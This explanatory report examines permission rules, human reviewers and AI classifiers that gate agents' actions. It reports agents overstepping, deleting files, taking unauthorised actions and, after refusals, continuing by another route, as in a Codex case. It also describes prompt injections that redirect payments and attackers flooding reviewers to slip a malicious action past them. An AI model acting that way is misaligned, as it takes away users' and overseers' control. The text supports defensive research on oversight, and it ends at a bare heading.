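A rule can use anything in the agent's request or in a record that the gate can look up, such as an amount, an account number or the time of day, but these usually don't show what the user wanted. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of an assistant with a tool for sending money. Using the tool is correct if the user asked it to refund the person who sent money last week, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule on the tool has to permit its use in both cases or forbid it in both.

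More detailed conditions reduce the problem but don't remove it. In Yu and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, one rule for the banking agent allowed payments only to people the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. The gate blocked every attempt to pay the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the injected payment to someone else in the history, which the rule permitted. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill, because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill itself. A payments agent would have the same problem with every new supplier.

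### How rules decay in use

Rules need upkeep because the systems around them change. A deny rule on a tool called "delete_record" does not block a new tool called "purge_record", and an approved-supplier list gets longer every year unless someone is responsible for removing names. Users also loosen rules to avoid interruptions.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allow any command outright and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, such as one that allows every command starting with "python". An interpreter rule is almost as broad as allowing any command, because Python can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, so an agent can put any action in a script and run it. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares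 of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. In the second, just under a quarter of all active users did. Anthropic also says the share is growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found one settings file that always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its approval checks switched off.

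Anthropic published its figures while making auto mode the default on several plans, so it had a reason to show that hand-written rules work badly. But the explanation is believable for both companies, because a broad rule ends the interruptions at once and any harm comes later. OpenAI's case also suggests that expertise offers little protection, since people who work at an AI company presumably know what Python can do.

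In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code and sends the commands they cover to its classifier. The settings file stays the same, so the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. This is a reasonable fix, but it replaces the user's rule with a model's judgement.

### Rules that a model writes

If fixed rules are too blunt and people maintain them badly, a model could write new ones for each task, as Progent does. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model writes a first policy from that request, allowing only a search for the email. The agent then finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. If one of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward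 the whole inbox to a stranger, the model might propose a rule that allows that too.

Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the new policy would allow any request that the current one refuses, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Other changes take effect automatically. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

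On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as both the worker agent and the rule-writer. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers set the system to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the results are evidence that the model wrote good rules but don't show whether the solver's check works. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

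*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a critical review from outside the project, argues that Progent's guarantees depend on hand-written policies being correct and complete, and that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the update step to relax them. Approval of expansions addresses the second objection if the approver is careful. The first still applies, because the gate will enforce a policy even if it is flawed.

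Yu and colleagues, who built a competing system, tested Progent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with their small open model. Progent did worse than in its developers' tests.

| System and tester | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the system | Tasks completed when not under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
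| NOMOS, Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

The re-run had so few tasks that the gap in completed tasks between the two systems could be chance. Of Progent's 16 failures against attacks, 12 came from two requests to pay a bill that didn't name the account to pay. A model that writes rules from the request alone can't restrict the payment to an account that the request doesn't mention.

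NOMOS takes its rules from the company's policy document instead. A language model extracts candidate rules, and ordinary software then checks them for defects. The software repaired or rejected about 37% of the candidates for the airline and 13% for the retailer. One candidate, drawn from the clause "authenticate the user before any action", blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. A person can easily spot that error in a single rule, but less easily in a list of 79 candidates.

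Sapien, a system from Google, handles the missing account number by letting rules refer to earlier steps. For the refund, its policy requires the agent to read the transaction history first. It then permits a payment only if the past week's transactions include the recipient as a sender and also include the amount. The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and the tools' documentation, but normally nothing an attacker could have altered.

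Tiffany and colleagues used a harsher test than the one for Progent. They assumed that the attacker completely controlled the worker agent, and looked for any sequence of permitted steps that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95% of attacks, against 83 to 87% for simple lists of allowed tools. The agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien's policies than with no policy. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of attacks in the full test, against 32.4% for the lists. The attacks there mostly misuse tools that the task needs. In one, the agent has to summarise interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wants it to turn a candidate's rejection into a "strong hire". A rule that restricts which file the agent writes to can't establish whether the summary is true.

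### What permission systems offer users

Michael and Roesner checked the 21 systems they surveyed for three qualities: little effort for the user, a formally defined policy, and enforcement that always gives the same answer. Each quality appeared in 11 or 12 systems, but no system fully had all three. Five combined low effort with consistent enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, although rules that nobody can revise are bound to go out of date. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) directly tests whether users write good rules.

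The two researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most offered a choice between frequent requests for approval and an AI reviewer that users could barely control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for the browser. The researchers set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the system had marked the request as not requiring approval. The only stricter setting was to block the tool.

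## Human reviewers: workload, delay and fatigue

Frequent requests for approval only work if people have time to answer them. The payments example needs 33.3 hours of review a day. Four people working eight hours without a break can clear 960 of the 1,000 requests, so the backlog grows by 40 a day. After 24 working days it reaches 960 requests, and every new payment waits a full working day for review.

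The team could also keep up by spending 115 seconds on each request instead of 120. A five-second cut would be hard to notice, so a shortage of reviewers may lead to hastier reviews without ever causing a queue.

### Why waiting times rise so steeply

A fifth person raises capacity to 1,200 requests a day, and the team is then busy 83% of the time. The other 17% is spare capacity, which keeps the queue short. Payments arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. When many requests arrive together, the team can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity.

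When 1,000 requests arrive a day, five reviewers can clear 25 more per hour than they receive, so they can work off a burst of 50 extra invoices in two hours. At 1,190 requests a day, they can clear only about one more per hour than they receive, and the same burst takes them a working week.

| Requests per day | Share of time five reviewers are busy | Time to clear 50 extra requests | Average wait before review |
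|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83% | 2 hours | 1.5 minutes |
| 1,100 | 92% | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1,150 | 96% | 8 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1,190 | 99% | 40 hours | 47 minutes |

The last column uses Erlang's formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that some reviews take much longer than others, and that the volume stays the same long enough for the queue to settle. The work grows by 19% from the first row to the last, and the average wait grows about thirtyfold.

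The 83% is also an optimistic estimate. If each reviewer loses an hour a day to breaks and meetings, five people have 35 hours a day between them and are busy 95% of the time, which is close to the third row.

### What the oversight costs

The Business Times put human oversight at 70 to 75% of variable running costs. That figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), an article for business leaders, where it describes agents that do customer-service tasks in banking in general. McKinsey names no bank and gives no method. It says only that the model's processing "frequently" accounts for 20 to 25% of these costs, the range usually quoted with the oversight figure.

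The percentages leave out fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance. A high percentage also doesn't mean that oversight is expensive, because oversight's share rises when processing gets cheaper. If a task costs $3 in oversight and $1 in processing, oversight is 75% of the total. If the processing cost halves, that share rises to 86%, even though the reviewers do the same work. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, and the total cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to $10–30.

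For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, a later McKinsey report goes further, suggesting that reviewers check samples instead of every output. It warns that in regulated banking this is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

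Sampling would solve the payments team's capacity problem, because one person could review a random fifth of the day's requests, 200 in all, in under seven hours. On average, though, that sample would contain only one of the day's five harmful payments. Sampling takes little reviewer time and gives an estimate of how often an agent goes wrong, but it stops few of the errors, so it suits work that somebody can correct afterwards.

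### What an approval rate can show

Even when there are enough reviewers, they may review poorly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The company takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

The 97% doesn't prove that, though it may be true. In the payments example, a flawless reviewer would approve 995 of 1,000 requests, or 99.5%, and a reviewer who let everything through without looking would approve 100%. An approval rate mostly reflects how many requests deserve approval, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To find out whether reviewers are careful, a company has to know which requests were harmful and measure the miss rate, the share of those that reviewers approved.

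The rejected plans show that users can say no. But users may reject a harmless plan because it isn't what they wanted, while most commands carry out something they have already agreed to. Some of the gap between 3% and 39% therefore comes from the difference in what users are asked to approve, though we can't tell how much from these figures.

Other numbers from Anthropic are better evidence of fatigue, or at least of impatience. About 62% of users have switched to a mode that skips permission prompts or have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode, which means the user has given up reviewing before the agent proposes anything.

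The same pattern appears in public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 such reports, most of which involved overwriting, deleting or leaking files. Harm was confirmed in 158, and the rest described a working attack or a weakness. The researchers judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to decide, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script does.

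In about three-quarters of the 105 reports, a prompt that nobody saw was at least part of the problem. The study can't show how often human review fails, because people report an agent that wiped their files but seldom report reading a prompt and refusing the action.

### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because the respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour.

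About 77% of them look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% look harder at requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it gives the least protection against harmful requests that look routine, such as a forged invoice from a known supplier for the usual amount.

Deadlines and repeated requests can also make people review less carefully. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the code, and shipped it once a test had worked. Another was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

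Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions which requests no longer need approval. If the payments gate did this, and a tired reviewer clicked through one supplier's invoices for a month, the gate would start allowing payments to that supplier without asking.

One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped requesting approval and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, so that "don't read my password file" can also mean "don't do anything that needs my password". This would also reduce the workload, because reviewers wouldn't have to refuse each variation of the same idea.

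### The irony of automation

Reviewers can recover from a tiring day overnight, but rebuilding lost skill takes longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in which operators are least prepared when their help is most needed. The more routine cases a system handles by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the more their skill and grasp of the situation decline.

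An accounts clerk who enters invoices by hand learns that a certain supplier bills about $900 a month and always quotes an order number. After two years of approving an agent's requests, the clerk may no longer know this and may not notice that an invoice for $1,840 without an order number is unusual.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can follow, so the person falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. As the agent does more of the work, the person gets less practice and becomes worse at spotting errors.

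Developers often train and evaluate agents on user signals, including approval. If a tired reviewer approves a request without reading it, the approval counts as a success, and later versions of the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and report no case of it.

Their paper argues a position and reviews other people's research, but it reports no experiment of its own. Some of the evidence is indirect. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing with AI is a different task from reviewing an AI's actions.

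Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act and the user has to keep track of a long plan in progress. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude more often than new users is weak evidence that some people do learn.

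A second objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but notes that an explanation can be wrong and that a tired reviewer may accept it instead of checking. It also recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. In the payments example, each reviewer might process 20 invoices a month by hand. This would take little time and would preserve the knowledge the clerk lost, but the paper doesn't test how much practice is enough.

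### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts the decline within a single stretch of work into a formula. If a reviewer has reached request number ℓ, the chance that they catch a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

- C = the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire
- s = the drop in reliability with each further request, set at 0.02
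- r_min = the lowest that reliability can fall, set at 0.2

With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. The catch rate falls to 50% by the 50th request and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

In the simulation, an automated guard gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score and escalates those at or above a threshold. Turan chose many hard cases and labelled 83 of the actions dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never run. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer.

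| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, safety is highest when the guard escalates only some of the actions. Escalating too few means the guard itself lets dangerous actions through, while escalating too many wears the reviewer out before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

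This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the peak follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and presents it as a reason to run a study with people. Turan also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes when fresh. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their detection rate fell, as in the model, but it started far lower.

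The formula is still useful for working out when fewer reviews would help. Suppose the five payments reviewers each have a capacity of 50 and handle 200 requests a day. Their average reliability is 48%, so they catch 2.4 of the five harmful payments. The company then writes a rule to release the 500 safest-looking requests without review. Each reviewer's load falls to 100, and average reliability rises to 76%.

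| Harmful payments among the 500 released | Harmful payments left for review | Harmful payments caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 (the average if the company picks at random) | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Halving the workload therefore improves safety only if the rule reliably picks out harmless payments. If two of the released payments had been harmful, the company would have been slightly safer leaving the reviewers with their full workload.

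### Flooding the reviewer

An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulates this with a reviewer whose capacity is 25, hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones.

A very cautious guard escalates 88% of the harmless actions. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has received 44 requests, and the malicious action is the 45th. By then the reviewer's reliability has dropped to 60%, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If more harmless actions come first, the attack's success rate rises to about 80%.

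A more selective guard escalates 26% of the harmless actions, so the same 50 actions produce only 13 requests and the reviewer is still fresh. The attack starts to work at around 100 harmless actions, succeeds 10% of the time at about 110, and reaches the same 80% success rate by about 250. A more selective guard therefore forces the attacker to use more harmless actions but doesn't prevent the attack.

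Flooding is also easier to notice than a single forged invoice. A fixed rule could hold all requests from a supplier that normally sends two invoices a month but has just sent 60. An attacker who controls the worker agent could get around this rule by spreading ordinary-looking filler requests across many suppliers.

### Prompts that state the consequence

Reviewers might catch more if the prompts included more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026).

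In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by comparing the file's history with the original request.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The most detailed kind showed the user's instruction and the action's effect, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't show whether the action broke the instruction.

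| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

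Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising the same facts around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence-based prompt than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, there were 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each prompt.

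Each session lasted about 20 minutes, so the study can't show whether people would still read the longer prompt at the hundredth request. The median decision also took twice as long with the prompt that stated the consequence as with the plainest one. If the payments team's review time doubled too, 1,000 reviews would take 67 hours and need more than eight people.

The other cost is wrongful refusals. If the study's rates held in the payments example, replacing the plain prompt with the consequence prompt would stop about 1.5 more harmful payments a day, saving roughly $3,100. Reviewers would also refuse 58 more harmless payments, costing $2,900 at $50 each, and the extra review time would cost another $2,000. Overall, the company would lose about $1,800 a day.

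The result in practice would probably be better than that. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to refuse, and the difference in legitimate approvals came from only 7 requests out of 120. Even so, the calculation suggests using the detailed prompt only for large payments, where stopping one more unsafe payment could cover the cost of a year of slower reviews.

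A consequence prompt also needs software that can work out the consequence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the rest, the reviewer would have seen a prompt with no sign of the problem.

### Fewer decisions, made in batches

Batching reduces interruptions by letting a reviewer judge a whole piece of work at once. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user has reviewed them all and accepted or discarded them. It still asks for the user's permission before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak.

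On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, with fewer requests to the user. The researchers hid harmful side effects in 11 further tasks, and the agents noticed and reversed them in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. Counting interruptions doesn't show whether a tired user would do so.

The payments team could do something similar by having the agent prepare the day's payments and releasing them together before the bank's deadline. A reviewer who sees the whole list can spot ten payments of $900 to one supplier. But reviewers may be tempted to skim a list of 200 payments, and batching delays urgent payments.

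Large batches have another drawback when later steps build on earlier ones, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Batches should therefore end where an error would start to spread. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou et al. in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. That finding is consistent with shorter batches, although it concerns preferences.

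Users could also reduce the number of prompts by setting rules in advance, but the evidence for this is discouraging. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that users wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an AI reviewer. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up.

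### Rotation and planted tests

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and moving reviewers between tasks. They base these ideas on research into automation and fatigue, but don't test them on people who approve agent actions. Turan's model can't be used to set the length of a break either, because the reviewer's load in it only increases.

The model supports spreading reviews across more people. If ten employees each reviewed 100 payments and spent the rest of the day on other work, they would catch 3.8 of the five harmful payments, against 2.4 for five employees reviewing 200 each. Total review time would stay at 33.3 hours, so the extra time would go mainly to training and switching between tasks. If the other work included processing invoices by hand, the reviewers would also keep up their skills.

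Planted test cases are the most useful of these remedies because they measure whether the others work. The company adds known harmful requests to the queue and counts how many the reviewers stop. The harness has to recognise the planted requests and withhold them from the bank even if a reviewer approves them.

Suppose the payments team plants 20 test cases a day, or four per reviewer. Reviewing them takes 40 minutes in total and costs $40. After 25 working days each reviewer has judged 100, and if a reviewer caught 80, the company would know that reviewer's catch rate to within about eight percentage points. Without planted cases, it would learn mainly from harmful payments discovered later, which are a biased sample because the best forgeries may never be discovered.

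The estimate holds only for the kinds of fraud that the company planted. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted requests, especially if the same few keep coming back. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into a performance score. They also warn that people start working towards a measure once they are judged by it. They suggest that missed cases should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. A company that punished every miss would teach its reviewers to refuse anything doubtful, which would lead to late fees and angry suppliers.

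## How a guardian agent reviews another agent

A guardian agent receives a written policy, the proposed action and part of the worker agent's record, and returns a verdict. Two examples are Auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex, both from spring 2026. Their developers have described the designs in some detail and published error rates. Both systems review coding work, so the payments figures below, which are based on those error rates, are only illustrative.

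### What auto mode sends to its classifier

According to Anthropic, auto mode's classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files outside the project, and the launch of subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task). It doesn't review file reads, edits inside the project, or any action that the user's own rules already decide.

Anthropic lets project edits skip the classifier because version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, allows the user to inspect and undo them. This works for ordinary source code, but less well for a file that another system acts on, such as one that specifies which servers should be running, because the edit may cause damage before anyone looks at it. According to *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, edits to a small set of protected paths, including Claude's own configuration,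 still go to the classifier.

The classifier works in up to two stages. In the first, it gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, which saves the compute that reasoning about them would take.

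The second stage can release actions but can't stop any that the first stage allowed, so it lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, it cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, while misses on real overeager actions rose from 6.6% to 17%.

### What the classifier can see

The classifier reads the user's messages, Claude's tool calls (except simple look-ups) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. It doesn't see Claude's explanations or tool results, mainly so that neither can lead it to a bad decision.

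Accuracy was another reason. The classifier did worse on the overeager cases when Anthropic added Claude's messages and the tool results, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

However, the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If Claude asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, Claude may have looked up the ID or made it up. A similar classifier at the payments gate would see a request to send $1,840 to an account, but not the invoice that gave the account number.

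Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Claude Code itself now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and shows the classifier the result. Developers can also attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read. If a command would delete a folder whose name comes only from earlier output, the classifier blocks it until Claude writes out the full path or the user names the folder.

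### When a request counts as permission

An overeager action is harmful because the user didn't authorise it, so the classifier has to judge permission as well as danger. It starts from the position that anything Claude chose to do by itself is unauthorised. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the order in which rules and requests then count:

1. A hard-deny rule blocks the action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending data outside the organisation.
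2. A soft-deny rule blocks actions such as deploying to production, unless one of the next two steps applies.
3. An allow rule makes an exception to a soft-deny rule.
4. An explicit request from the user overrides any soft block that remains, provided that it describes the exact action.

A request to "clean up the repo" therefore doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. In the payments example, a request to "settle this week's invoices" doesn't authorise paying next week's.

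Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The classifier enforces the limit until the user lifts it, and Claude can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But Claude Code condenses conversations that get too long, which may remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that matters.

Companies can add their own rules in ordinary prose, but a developer's allow rule can override the organisation's soft-deny rule. And if someone writes a new hard-deny list and leaves out the entry "$defaults", the new list replaces the built-in rule against data leaks instead of adding to it.

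In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Clear consent can mislead the classifier too. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded access agent defences leave open, tested auto mode by prompting Claude to propose particular tool calls. It reports that auto mode allowed every call presented when the researchers put the instruction in the user's message. This mostly follows from the fourth step above, and it means auto mode gives users little protection against their own bad instructions.

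A user may also approve a command without knowing everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because users had asked for exactly those commands. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. The paper's system, CAPER, first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. For the database update, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and CAPER blocked the command.

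Approval with CAPER took a median of 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same reviewer took without the report. Two cases chosen by a competing system's developers don't show how often auto mode makes this mistake. The method also requires software to rehearse the action, which is easy for a database update and much harder for a bank transfer.

### What happens after auto mode refuses

A refusal goes back to Claude with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In most sessions the stated reason is now just "Blocked by classifier". The lack of detail makes it harder for Claude to find an acceptable alternative, but also to disguise the same action.

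Auto mode pauses after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes once the user approves the action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals but not the session total.

A long session can reach 20 false alarms even when every action is harmless. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, that takes about 5,000 reviewed actions on average.

The rule for unattended sessions has become weaker. In March 2026, Claude Code ended the process when refusals reached either limit. Under the later documentation, the refused action still doesn't run, but Claude keeps working, so an agent pursuing a forbidden result can keep trying.

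### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower scope, because it considers only requests from Codex to leave the sandbox. These include requests to run commands that need wider permissions, make blocked network connections, edit files outside the permitted folders, and visit a new website. OpenAI says the feature changes the reviewer without giving Codex new permissions.

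The reviewer is also a Codex agent. It sees a condensed record of the user's messages, the worker agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the worker agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it could therefore read the invoice before judging the payment, but it would also read anything an attacker had written there.

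Its policy is public. It tells the reviewer to block four kinds of action:

- sending private data or passwords to untrusted destinations
- searching for credentials
- weakening security broadly or permanently
- destroying things when there is a significant risk of irreversible damage

A company can replace part of the policy with its own text, which takes precedence over a user's version. The reviewer also considers the user's intentions, so it may approve a risky action the user explicitly requested.

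When the reviewer refuses, Codex receives the reason and must either find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the current turn (the work that follows one message from the user). Because the second limit covers only recent reviews, false alarms don't build up over a long task as they do in auto mode. But an agent could have one request in six refused indefinitely without reaching that limit.

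Codex treats a timeout differently from a refusal and tells the worker agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. This is sensible, because an agent that treated every timeout as a refusal would abandon harmless work.

Users can override a refusal, but only for one retry of the exact action. The retry goes through the reviewer again with a note of the user's approval, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

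### Changes since the summer of 2026

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says a later version extended this to every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic has also added the hard-deny rules and a check on whether code is going to a public or private destination. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

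The model that now reviews for Codex is harder to identify. OpenAI's April figures came from GPT-5.4. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a blog post, reports that OpenAI replaced that name in the reviewer's code with "codex-auto-review" on 16 April. OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for users who sign in with ChatGPT, according to *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes. Anthropic mentioned in August that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of the change log, lists work around November on reusing the reviewer's history. The spring figures therefore describe earlier versions of both systems.

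### The published error rates

Both companies tested their own products. Ji, Li and colleagues ran what they call the first independent evaluation of auto mode, using the AmPermBench benchmark (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026).

| System and tester | Test cases | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic, March 2026 | Real actions from staff sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |
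| Auto mode, Anthropic, March 2026 | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% misses |
| Auto mode, Anthropic, March 2026 | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% misses |
| Auto-review, OpenAI, April 2026 | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Not published | 99.1% approved |
| Auto-review, OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | Not published | 90.3% caught (9.7% misses) |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | All actions that changed something in ambiguous tasks | 253 | 81.0% misses |
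| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Those the classifier reviewed | 160 | 70.3% misses, 31.9% false alarms |

The 17% is the most relevant of Anthropic's figures because it comes from real mistakes, but it is based on only 52 cases. If nine of them got through, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later.

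OpenAI's 99.1% figure comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who measured what share of user-approved requests the reviewer also approved. If users were right to approve all of them, the false alarm rate was 0.9%. But people approve many requests without reading them, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been justified.

Auto-review's miss rate of 9.7% does not show that it is better than auto mode, which has a miss rate of 17%. OpenAI used synthetic cases, and overeager actions written for a test may be easier to recognise than real ones.

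OpenAI also reports that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In the company's snapshot, only 3 of the 720 requests that would have interrupted a user did so, a similar reduction by a factor of 240. These figures measure the reviewer's convenience, not the quality of its decisions, because a reviewer that approved everything would never stop for a person.

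### Why AmPermBench gives much worse results

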